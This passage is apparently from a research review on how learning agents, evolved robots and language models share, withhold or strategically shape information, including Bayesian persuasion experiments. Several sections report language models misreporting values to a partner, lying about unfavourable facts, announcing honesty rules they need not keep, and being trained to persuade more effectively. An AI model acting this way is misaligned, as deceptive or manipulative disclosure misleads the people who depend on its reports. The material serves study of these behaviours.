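Even the successful agents often told each other less than they could have. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both terms, the first agent went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. They had settled on a mediocre code, which an observer might mistake for withholding even though the agents shared every reward.

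These tests leave open whether the same help would work between agents with conflicting interests. Eccles and colleagues warn that both terms could then make an agent easier to exploit. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) studied such agents in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a reward for influence. In their games, five agents each earn rewards for the apples they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many too quickly.

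The influence reward compares another agent's likely actions after the message actually sent with its average behavior across all the messages the sender could have sent. The bigger the difference, the more reward the sender gets. Groups trained with the influence reward earned a total of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. Agents with the same channel but no influence reward did worse for most of training.

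Jaques and colleagues argue that messages must be useful to the receiver to influence it, because the receiver learns how to act only from the apples it collects and can ignore unhelpful messages. Across 100 training conditions, agents that responded more to messages collected more apples, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But agents that had learned better in general might have both responded more and collected more. The argument also depends on receivers continuing to learn. Blumenkamp and Prorok studied a team that had stopped learning, and it responded to a newcomer's messages and performed worse as a result. Jaques and colleagues also caution that lying might benefit agents that meet only once.

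It is also unclear whether the influence reward worked by helping agents discover how to communicate or by changing their incentives to do so. In Cleanup, it worked best when the apples a sender collected didn't count toward the reward for its messages, which removed any selfish reason to mislead. The experiment therefore can't establish why the ordinary self-interested agents had failed to communicate.

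The influence reward does not work everywhere either. Eccles and colleagues tried it in both of their tasks and found no significant benefit. They point out that the most influential symbol may be the same whatever the sender sees. A sender that always transmits that symbol would then earn the reward without informing anyone.

### Changing the bargain

More recent work lets agents change their incentives as well as their messages. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) let agents propose future plans and choose whether to commit to them. In mixed-motive tasks, these agents learned faster and earned higher rewards than agents trained by comparable methods. Binding proposals also helped the self-interested bargainers in 2018, but the rules made those proposals binding.

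Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, studied a sender that commits to a rule for giving advice. The sender recommends the receiver's best action with probability p and its own preferred action otherwise. It wants p to be as low as possible, but the receiver will follow the advice only if doing so earns at least as much as acting alone. Suppose the receiver would earn 10 from advice that was always in its interest, 2 from advice that was always in the sender's, and 4 on its own. The lowest acceptable p is then (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. If the receiver could see more for itself and earn 8 alone, p would have to be at least 0.75. The learning agents followed this pattern. The advice favoured the sender when the receiver saw little and favoured the receiver when it saw more.

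A simpler test has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem. A professor who wants every student hired writes to a recruiter who wants only the strong ones, a third of the total. In theory, the professor should recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. Simple trial-and-error learners often settled close to this, recommending all the strong students and 45 per cent of the weak ones. They also learned the reverse, with the recruiter hiring the students whom the professor had not recommended.

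Sreenivas and Larson then let the sender ask for a share of the receiver's reward. If the share is large enough, the sender does best by giving only advice that helps the receiver. But the sender learned to ask for a larger share when the receiver saw less, and it captured much of the value of its information. Giving the sender a share of the reward can therefore produce full disclosure without making the receiver much better off.

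Language models already share a language, so they don't have to invent a code. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models drew on a limited supply. When their goals competed most, conversation raised their joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent. Much of the benefit probably came from keeping their combined requests within the supply, since exceeding it hurt both models. They did this in 21.8 per cent of rounds without conversation and 69.5 per cent with it. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when only the partner stood to gain.

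*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model that had more to gain from misleading its partner. It knew the value of every square on a map and reported these values to a second model, which chose first and couldn't check them. The models were rewarded for both joint success and individual advantage. The informed model kept talking, but it often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2, so that its partner took the inflated squares and left the better ones.

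## Can agents learn to inform partners and hide from rivals?

Agents give away information through their actions as well as their messages. An animal that stays in one place to eat shows others where the food is, even if it makes no sound. Biologists call this kind of information a cue, because the behaviour reveals something but did not develop for that purpose. A cue that helps a rival harms the agent, so selection or training may lead the agent to hide it. But if a partner is watching too, hiding the cue also deprives the partner of useful information.

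### Robots that dimmed their lights

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied cues in simulated robots that evolved instead of learning. A small neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the network's connection strengths. The robots moved around a square arena, three metres across, that contained a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving right up to them. It gained a point for each time step at the food and lost one for each time step at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light, visible to other robots, without losing points.

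The robots foraged in 100 groups of 10. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place. After each generation, the 200 robots with the best individual scores supplied the genes for the next 1,000, with some mixing and random mutation. The new robots were assigned to groups at random, so helping groupmates gave a robot's relatives no special advantage. The team ran this process for 500 generations and repeated it 20 times.

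In the first experiment, the blue lights came on at random half of the time, so they couldn't be messages. But as the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, their lights became concentrated there too. After generation 2, the blue light was always more intense near the food, and after generation 9, the robots moved towards the light.

To measure this cue, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each. Their index is 0 if the food is equally likely in any quarter and 1 if the ranking always shows which quarter it is in. If the food were in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent, the index would be 0.12.

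In the second experiment, the robots' genes controlled the light. The index rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16, then fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. By the end, they lit up near the food only 13 per cent of the time on average, down from 50 per cent at the start.

Mitri and colleagues explain why the information never disappeared completely. When the light reliably indicates food, other robots follow it, so a robot that lights up while feeding soon has competition. Its score falls and its genes become rarer. As more robots stop lighting up at the food, the light becomes less reliable and the population evolves to follow it less. A robot that still lights up there then attracts fewer competitors and loses little. Eventually, selection against lighting up is so weak that mutation restores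 the behavior as fast as selection removes it.

The timing fits this explanation, since the robots' attraction to blue light peaked at generation 36, well after the amount of information did. The direct evidence is weaker. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to the light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

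Crowding also makes the cue hard to remove. Suppose eight robots are at the food and the other two, elsewhere in the arena, light up half of the time. The feeding area covers only 2.4 per cent of the arena, so the eight would have to light up just 0.3 per cent of the time for the blue light to be no denser there than elsewhere. In a further test, the team cut the rates of mutation and mixing to a hundredth of their previous level. Lighting near the food fell by a third, but the information did not fall, because the robots had become better foragers and more of them were at the food.

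Because selection was weak, the robots also remained very different from one another. In the last 10 generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near the food, while 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half of the time. About a third moved away from blue light, although the average robot still moved towards it. Testing only a few robots could therefore be badly misleading about how much the population concealed.

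### When the group shares the benefit

These robots had little reason to help one another. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had already used almost the same arena to test what happens when robots do have a reason. Each group consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Selection favoured either the best individuals or every member of the best groups. For comparison, the team also evolved robots whose blue lights did not work.

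| Members of a group | Selection favours | Effect of working lights on foraging | Time lit at the poison, in populations that marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Better | 82.3% |
| Clones | Best individuals | Better | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Better | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse | – |

Either kinship or group selection was enough to make the lights useful. A clone that attracts others to the food may lower its own score, but the robots it helps carry the same genes. Under group selection, an unrelated robot reproduces only if its group does well, so it benefits from its groupmates' success. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, reports that working lights improved foraging by between 7 and 17 per cent when robots evolved with kinship, group selection, or both.

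Robots with shared interests sometimes evolved the less effective of two signalling codes. Among clones under group selection, robots in 12 of the 20 populations lit up near the food and generally moved towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided the light. Populations that marked the food scored higher on average (260 compared with 197), but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have misled its groupmates or misread their signals.

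When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they tended to light up away from the food, but in 17 of 20 populations they moved towards blue light anyway. Floreano and colleagues called this deception, though the later experiment suggests it was mostly withholding information. The robots kept following the light because so many of them gathered at the food that blue light was still a weak sign of where it was.

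Working lights nevertheless reduced these robots' foraging by 4.7 per cent. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3 per cent of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which scored almost nothing. But even if those few had scored zero, they would have lowered the average by only about 2.3 per cent, so they can explain at most about half of the loss.

Agents should share more information when they are more closely related to their groupmates. Suppose that when an agent lights up at the food, a groupmate gains 100 points and the signaller loses 20. In kin selection theory, the groupmate's gain is multiplied by relatedness, r, which here is the probability that the groupmate is the signaller's clone. Signalling should spread if 100r is more than 20, so r must be above 0.2.

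In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2010), Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, using groups of eight robots and 30 populations at each level. For example, a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of 0.25. As relatedness increased, the robots' blue light became a more reliable guide to food (a correlation of 0.58), and foraging improved too. Foraging did not improve significantly with relatedness among robots that couldn't see blue light, which is strong evidence that communication caused the improvement.

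The robots' total use of the light had no significant relationship with relatedness, because relatedness mainly affected where they lit up. Total use did rise with relatedness when robots lost points for using the light. More lighting went with better foraging in populations of clones (a correlation of 0.88) but with worse foraging in populations of unrelated robots (−0.49). So counting an agent's messages does not show whether it is withholding information.

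Bacteria show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment in which bacteria evolved at different levels of relatedness. At lower relatedness, a gene involved in making their chemical signal became less active, and the signalling system partly broke down.

### Training an agent to show or hide its goal

The robots evolved to dim their lights only after many generations among competitors. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to reveal or conceal its goal before it had met anyone else. The agent knows which of several goals will bring a reward, while an observer has to infer this from the agent's behaviour. Training maximises

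J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S),

where E[r] is the agent's expected reward. The second term is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its goal G, given its position S. It measures how much an observer who knows the agent's position could learn about the goal from its next move. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it.

To calculate this information, Strouse and colleagues compare the agent's policy for its actual goal, π_g, with its average policy across all goals, π₀. The information is the average, over the goals and positions that occur, of

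Σ π_g(a|s) log₂ [π_g(a|s) / π₀(a|s)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, one to the upper left and one to the upper right. If the agent always moves towards the correct side, its move conveys 1 bit. If it moves up whichever goal it has, its move conveys nothing. If it moves up half of the time and towards the correct side otherwise, its move conveys half a bit on average.

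The first test used a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. The correct corner was worth 1 and the wrong one −1. With β at 0.025, the agent moved sideways in most squares and so revealed its goal immediately. With β at −0.025, it went up as far as it could before turning, which hid its goal without making the route longer.

The researchers then stopped training this agent and introduced an observer, which learned to find the correct corner by watching it. A friendly agent would want the observer to succeed, while a rival would want to arrive first. The observer took about 30 per cent longer to reach the corner when the agent hid its goal than when the agent revealed it, and the agent arrived first more often. Agents trained without the extra term fell in between, though closer to those that revealed their goal. The team reported the best of ten observers for each agent,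 so the delay was not simply due to a poorly trained observer.

In the second test, each player needed a key to open the correct door and could pick up only one. The observer had the shorter route, so it could win if it learned early which door to use. The informed agent could reveal its goal by taking the key for the correct door, or hide it by making a detour to a master key that opened both doors. Without the extra term, or with a positive β of 0.25, the informed agent took the direct route, and the observer beat or tied with it in almost every game. With β at −0.25, the agent learned to make the detour in about half of the training runs. Against the agents that learned the detour, the observer won or tied much less than half of the time.

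The experiments show that training can make an agent accept a lower reward to conceal what it knows, though it doesn't do so reliably. They don't show that an agent can learn whom to inform, because the researchers chose the sign of β in advance. Each agent also had only one observer. If a partner and a rival both saw the same moves and interpreted them equally well, no value of β would let the agent inform one and not the other.

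### One message, two audiences

An agent that speaks to a partner in front of a rival faces the same difficulty. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when such a sender is credible. The model has two states and two receivers, each of whom chooses between two actions and wants to match the state. Let v₁ and v₂ be what the sender gains in each state if the first receiver chooses correctly instead of incorrectly, and let w₁ and w₂ be the same for the second receiver. A negative value means that the sender would prefer that receiver to be wrong.

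The sender can be honest with the first receiver in private only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and with the second only if neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative. A public message influences both receivers at once, so the sender can be honest in public only if neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative.

Suppose an agent knows which of two sites holds supplies. It gains 3 if its partner goes to the right site and loses either 2 or 5 if its rival does. The last row of the table describes a firm that wants lenders to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low.

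| Audiences | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Honest with first alone? | Honest with second alone? | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner and mild rival | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partner and strong rival | 3, 3 | −5, −5 | Yes | No | No |
| Lenders and union | 3, −2 | −2, 3 | No | No | Yes |

With a mild rival, the sender gains more from helping its partner than it loses from informing the rival, so it can be honest in public. It would still prefer a private channel: if the sites are equally likely and the rival has to guess, a private message earns the sender 3 − 1 = 2 on average, compared with 1 from a public message. With a strong rival, nobody can believe a public message, so the partner has to guess too, even though the sender would have told it the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

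Neither the lenders nor the union can believe what the firm tells them privately, because it would always claim high profits to lenders and low profits to the union. When the firm speaks publicly, these incentives counteract each other. Overstating profits to please the lenders would also lead the union to demand higher wages, so the firm's statement becomes credible.

A sender may prefer to stay silent even when it could send an honest message. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants to keep both. If each would stay for an even chance at the promotion, announcing the winner would only drive the other away.

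In this model, a sender that can be honest with each receiver in private can also be honest with both in public. That may not hold in richer settings. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the sender three possible types and found cases where it could convey information in private but no public message was credible. The basic idea does have some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence from a laboratory experiment that adding a second audience changes how the sender and the first audience communicate.

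Rival teams of neural agents might respond to eavesdropping by inventing a code that only their own members understand. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two competing teams. In each team, one agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other asked questions in arbitrary symbols and then had to name two of these attributes. In some conditions, each team could overhear the other's symbols during part of its training.

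The messages did not become less informative. The mutual information between one agent's message and its teammate's action averaged 0.78 for the winning team with overhearing and 0.81 when the teams also competed for reward, compared with 0.72 for the better of two teams trained separately. These teams' accuracy on new objects was 66 per cent with overhearing alone, 78 per cent with overhearing and competition, and 58 per cent with separate training. Results varied widely across the ten runs in each condition, so the evidence that overhearing by itself made messages more informative is weak.

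The teams had little reason to hide anything. Each had its own object and task, so a team could not learn the answer it needed by overhearing its rival's. A team that answered correctly earned the same reward whether or not its rival succeeded. If a team failed, its penalty was ten times larger when its rival succeeded. Liang and colleagues also removed the overheard symbols when they tested the agents, because they wanted to know whether competition improved communication within a team. A test of whether agents learn to hide information from eavesdroppers would need both teams to describe the same object and compete to identify it first.

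## Can agents be trained to disclose selectively?

Bayesian persuasion requires a sender to mix honest and misleading messages in proportions that keep the receiver listening. Agents don't learn to do this from ordinary rewards, but several changes to training make it possible.

### Why rewards alone lead to cheap talk

In the earlier example of the professor and the recruiter, a third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every hire. The professor's best rule is to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones.

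Suppose a learning professor recommends all the strong students and 40 per cent of the weak ones. Five in nine recommended students are then strong, so the recruiter hires everyone recommended. Recommending a weak student earns the professor 1 and staying silent earns 0, so training makes the professor recommend weak students more often. The same is true at 45 per cent and at 50. Above 50 per cent, most recommended students are weak, so the recruiter stops hiring and the professor earns nothing, even for the strong students.

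Calvano and colleagues give two reasons why such a learner can produce only cheap talk. First, the receiver can't tell an experimental message from an ordinary one, so it can't respond to the experiment. A professor that tries not recommending one weak student loses a hire and gains no extra trust. Second, the learner keeps separate estimates for strong and weak students, so it never accounts for how recommending weak students undermines its recommendations of strong ones.

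To learn persuasion, the sender has to compare whole rules, taking into account how the receiver would respond to each. Some training setups already have this structure. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a teacher that commits to a selection of tasks, lets a student learn from them, and is judged by what the student eventually does.

### Building the receiver's interests into training

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made two changes to the sender's training. The first, the signalling gradient, adjusts the sender's network in proportion to the average of

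W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(σ|s) + ∇ log π(a|σ)].

Here φ(σ|s) is the probability that the sender sends message σ in state s, π(a|σ) is the probability that the receiver answers with action a, and W(s, a) is the sender's expected reward from that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the sender's weights. The first term in the brackets makes messages that led to good results more likely, as ordinary training does. The second accounts for how a change in the message would change the receiver's action. The calculation requires access to the receiver's network and holds it fixed, so it leaves out how the receiver would relearn what a message means.

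The second change penalises the sender when the receiver would do better to respond to a message as if it were a different one. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, the recruiter gains 1/3 − 2x/3 by hiring on recommendation. When x exceeds one half, this gain is negative, and training subtracts the shortfall, multiplied by a weight λ, from the professor's reward. Beyond that point, each further weak student recommended adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty, so the professor should stop at one half if λ is greater than 1. The penalty counts strong and weak students in the same sum, which gives the professor the link between them that the ordinary learner lacked.

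Lin and colleagues ran each method at least 15 times. The table shows the kind of outcome each method reached and the theoretical payoffs for that outcome. DIAL, an earlier method designed for cooperative agents, passes corrections from the receiver's network back to the sender.

| Training method | Who gets recommended | Professor's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Letters carry no information | 0 | 0 |
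| Signalling gradient alone | Letters carry no information | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Strong students only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Either gradient with the penalty | All strong students and almost half of the weak ones | about 2/3 | about 0 |

In this task, the penalty accounted for all of the improvement. The signalling gradient did help in a longer task, where the sender had to steer a receiver around a grid over many moves.

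These senders learned to disclose selectively because the researchers included the receiver's interests in the senders' training objective. Doing so can also make senders more honest. When Lin and colleagues required the receiver to gain at least ε from the messages, the sender became more honest as ε increased to about 0.15, at which point it disclosed nearly everything.

A receiver that plans ahead could demand such a margin. For example, the recruiter could push the professor to be more honest by refusing to hire anyone, even when the letters are worth following. Lin and colleagues point out that the theory of persuasion usually assumes a short-sighted receiver, and that finding the best way to persuade a far-sighted one is NP-hard.

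### Letting the sender try out whole rules

Sreenivas and Larson dealt with the problem more directly. Their professor chose among 63 complete rules, each specifying how often to recommend strong students and how often to recommend weak ones. It kept each rule for 50 students, and the recruiter saw the rule along with every letter. The professor's reward for a rule therefore reflected how the recruiter responded to it.

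This is why their learners came close to the theoretical optimum, recommending 45 per cent of the weak students. Over 200,000 letters, the professor averaged 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06. The rule should earn the professor 0.63, but the professor also spent time trying worse rules, which probably explains much of the difference. When the researchers offered 153 rules in finer steps, the professor's average fell to 0.45. The method would quickly become impractical in larger problems. With 21 states and 21 messages, as in the game that Calvano and colleagues studied, there are 21²¹ rules even if the sender never randomises.

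For a larger task, Sreenivas and Larson therefore reduced the rule to a single number, the probability p that the sender recommends the move that is best for the receiver rather than the one that is best for the sender. A receiver moves around a ten-by-ten grid that always contains one apple and one diamond. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends each move. The receiver learns whether to follow the advice or head for the nearest apple it can see.

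The receiver earns 1 per apple and nothing for diamonds. The sender earns cos θ per apple and sin θ per diamond, so the angle θ determines how much their interests conflict. At 0 degrees both earn rewards only for apples, at 45 the sender earns the same for either item, and at 90 it earns rewards only for diamonds. The receiver sees about a tenth of the grid in one version and about half in the other. In some runs the sender can also demand a share of the receiver's reward in exchange for advice, and the receiver can only accept or refuse.

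| Angle θ | Share of grid seen | Free advice: receiver / sender | Priced advice: receiver / sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | a tenth | 53.7 / 53.7 | 6.3 / 78.5 |
| 45° | a tenth | 33.2 / 49.5 | 5.5 / 69.3 |
| 60° | a tenth | 11.0 / 49.4 | 3.8 / 50.5 |
| 90° | a tenth | −6.3 / 47.7 | −3.4 / 34.8 |
| 0° | half | 53.7 / 53.7 | 20.1 / 81.0 |
| 45° | half | 46.6 / 32.2 | 20.8 / 56.7 |
| 60° | half | 43.3 / 18.2 | 23.6 / 34.0 |
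| 90° | half | 35.3 / −3.4 | 20.2 / 6.5 |

Before any points are exchanged for advice, each reward is about 21 points below the value of the objects collected, which suggests that moving reduces the reward.

When the receiver saw little, the conflict reduced its reward far more than the sender's. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the sender's reward from free advice fell by only 6 points, while the receiver's fell by 60. The sender typically chose a p of 0, recommending only the moves it wanted. The receiver still did better by following this advice than by acting alone, which earned it −20.8. It picked up about 15 apples on the way to the sender's diamonds, but found almost none by itself.

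A receiver that saw half of the grid could earn a reward of 11.7 alone, so the sender had to offer better advice, and at 90 degrees the sender's own reward was negative. A better search method also protected the receiver. In a separate test, Sreenivas and Larson gave the receiver with the narrow view a more systematic way to search, and the number of diamonds it collected for the sender at 90 degrees fell from 69 to 48.

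The sender also revealed information when it would have done better to stay silent. At 180 degrees it loses a point for every apple, and a receiver with a narrow view finds almost none without advice. With advice the receiver found about 15, and the sender's reward was −35.4, compared with an expected −21 or so from silence. However, the sender could not stay silent, because the model requires it to recommend a move at every step.

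When the sender charged for advice at 45 degrees, a receiver with the narrow view collected more apples (59 instead of 53) and half as many diamonds, but it paid so much for the advice that its reward fell from 33.2 to 5.5. Even a sender with the same interests as the receiver charged for information it would otherwise have given for free. Pricing lowered the two players' combined reward at every angle and visibility tested, though sometimes only slightly.

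Giving the sender a share of the receiver's reward doesn't always make it honest either. Sreenivas and Larson show that the sender prefers full disclosure only if its share exceeds the reward it loses by being honest divided by the reward the receiver gains. For the professor, both amounts are 2/3, so the recruiter would have to hand over its entire reward.

### Training language models to persuade

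Cheng and You gave language models a persuasion task and trained a small model to persuade better. A sender model argues for a claim, often on a controversial topic, and a receiver model states its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The persuasion gain is how many points the receiver moves in the sender's direction. Across 475 test cases, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, while GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62.

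The team then trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 2,700 cases, rewarding it for persuading the same receiver, whose weights stayed fixed. They tested the trained model on that receiver and two others. The figures are for PPO, and the other standard training method they tried gave similar results.

| Receiver | One message: before / after training | Three rounds: before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.38 |
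| Mistral-7B | 1.21 / 1.45 | 1.34 / 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to the new receivers, so the sender had done more than find a weakness in one model. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. An untrained sender moved Mistral by more than a point with a single message.

Gains this large are hard to explain as Bayesian persuasion. A rational receiver's beliefs must, on average, stay where they started, so the sender can profit only by moving them just past the point where the answer changes. If the seven answers cover equal ranges of belief, this cannot raise the average answer by a full point. So some receivers were probably too easily swayed. Cheng and You had 45 people judge 149 conversations, and on the whole they found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable in direction and size. But a change can look reasonable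 in one conversation and still be too large for a receiver that knows how the sender selects its arguments.

Cheng and You define how much a message reveals as the mutual information between the message and the state, given the conversation so far, but they estimate it from how similar the messages are in meaning. The stronger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, which could mean that the models released information gradually or just that they tried a new appeal each time. Many of these debates also have no hidden fact that only the sender knows. So although the study is good evidence that rewards can make a small model more persuasive, it only weakly supports the claim that the model learned what to withhold.

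### Putting the rule into words

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to the theory by telling the receiver the sender's rule. Their sender is a language model that writes, for example, a recommendation letter from a description of a student. The model's weights stay fixed while a search program looks for better instructions, such as which tone to adopt. The program copies the important parts of these instructions into the receiver's prompt, so the sender can't announce one rule and follow another.

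The team tested this on the professor's problem, the prosecutor's problem and a game in which police tell drivers which roads they are patrolling. Across 20 runs, the senders learned to report favourable facts honestly and misreport some unfavourable ones, as they should in theory. After ten rounds of search on a simplified version, each player could gain only about 0.1 by switching to its best reply.

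Removing the announcement had little effect on how often the sender lied, but removing a penalty like the one Lin and colleagues used changed the results considerably. Li and colleagues suggest that a sender's need for a good reputation can replace an announced rule. The search also adapts the receiver's instructions to the sender's behaviour, so a simpler explanation may be that the receiver can learn the rule without being told.

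The sender lied less when it met the same receiver five times and the receiver remembered their earlier meetings. During the search, the sender was fairly honest at first, then found that it gained by lying, then lied less as the receiver retaliated by ignoring it. Li and colleagues conclude that a commitment works only if the receiver accepts it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) likewise treats choosing a rule and committing to the receiver to follow it as separate steps.

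*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the second step by having the persuader describe its own honesty within the message. A persuader selling a car might say that, if the car is bad, it has an 80 per cent chance of lying and a 20 per cent chance of admitting the fault. It then calls the car good and invites the buyer to work out the odds that this is true.

He and colleagues tried this with eight persuader models and five receiver models on 100 everyday scenarios. When the persuader knew the relevant probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 won acceptance 98 per cent of the time by saying it was honest and showing the calculation, compared with 58 per cent for a simple appeal and 56 per cent for a stronger set of rhetorical techniques. When the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, a version in ordinary language without calculations did best,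 at 96 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the simple appeal. Smaller models could learn the technique by imitating successful conversations. After training on about 1,700 of them, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 51 to 95 per cent with the calculated version.

### Is an announced rule a commitment?

Nothing forces the car seller to keep to the 80 per cent lying rate it announces. Suppose that half of the cars are good. If the seller lies about 80 per cent of the bad ones, a buyer who hears "good" should put the chance of a good car at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent. If the seller makes the same announcement but lies about every bad car, the chance is only 50 per cent. A buyer who needs 55 per cent to accept, and who believes the announcement, will buy in either case. The persuaders built by He and colleagues choose the stated figure to be as persuasive as possible while still making acceptance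 look worthwhile. Their success is measured by acceptance, so they gain nothing by keeping to the figure.

A receiver that can't check the rule should therefore treat the announcement as more cheap talk, but the models did not. In a comparison by He and colleagues, receivers that had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 per cent of the time when the calculations were correct, 56 per cent when they were wrong and 75 per cent when they were irrelevant to the decision. The receivers noticed many of the errors, but irrelevant calculations persuaded them nearly as often as correct ones. Some of the 25 AI researchers who compared the messages also said that the calculations made them seem more authoritative, even when the researchers had not fully verified the arithmetic. He and colleagues warn that wide use of such techniques could erode trust over time, though their conversations were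 too short to show this.

Receivers could instead learn the sender's rule from experience, as *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) proposes. This is slow when the rule is close to the theoretical optimum. If the professor recommends 45 per cent of the weak students, 52.6 per cent of the recommended students are strong. The recruiter would need to see the outcomes for about 1,400 of them before the difference from an even chance exceeded the usual margin of error. If the professor recommended only 25 per cent of the weak students, two-thirds of the recommended students would be strong, and about 35 outcomes would be enough. A sender that has to earn its receiver's trust therefore has a reason to be more honest than one whose rule the receiver already knows.

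The receiver also needs a fair sample, because a professor that reports only its successes can make any rule look good. In *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026), the receiver therefore learns from certified records that the sender doesn't select. The receiver's ability to retaliate is another safeguard. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) proves that a sender with no power to commit can still earn the full persuasion payoff in equilibrium if the receiver has a suitable way to punish it. However, that sender persuades by running experiments, so the receiver has results to weigh as well as the sender's description of itself.

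Even under an enforceable disclosure rule, the sender can still choose its wording. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) separate the disclosure rule from the framing, which is language that doesn't depend on the state but changes what the receiver believes before any disclosure. In their example, a clothing brand's slogan is the framing, and its discounts, which vary with product quality, are the disclosure. They use language models to predict how a slogan will change beliefs and to search for better slogans.

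Framing can make a known rule harmful to the receiver. Suppose the professor's description of the university leads the recruiter to think that 40 per cent of students are strong, when the true figure is still a third. The recruiter will then accept the professor's recommendations even if they include two-thirds of the weak students, instead of half. The professor's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.78 per student, and the recruiter loses 0.11 on average, even though it knows the rule and the professor follows it.

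## Do language models withhold when the stated payoffs reward it?

The reinforcement learners in Condorelli and Furlan's cheap-talk game practiced for hundreds of thousands of rounds and learned to send less informative messages when the bias was larger. A language model can play the same game from a written description, but it gets no practice, so it has to work out from the stated payoffs whether to be vague, much as Cai and Wang's students did.

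### The cheap-talk game as a prompt

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each prompt stated the true state, the model's bias and what the model stood to gain, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. Every model received the same 200 randomly drawn states for each combination of bias and prompt. With later additions, the team collected 39,569 responses.

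The team began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. It later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The team excluded Llama from the pooled figures because 16.4 per cent of its answers broke the required format.

The team simulated the receiver rather than using a live one. It estimated how each model's messages related to the true states, then used the state estimated from each message as the receiver's action. It decoded each message with a rule fitted only to other messages.

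| Bias b | Normalised mutual information: models | Normalised mutual information: best equilibrium | Sender's loss: models (median) | Sender's loss: best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They usually reported the true state plus the bias, which the receiver could subtract. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum.

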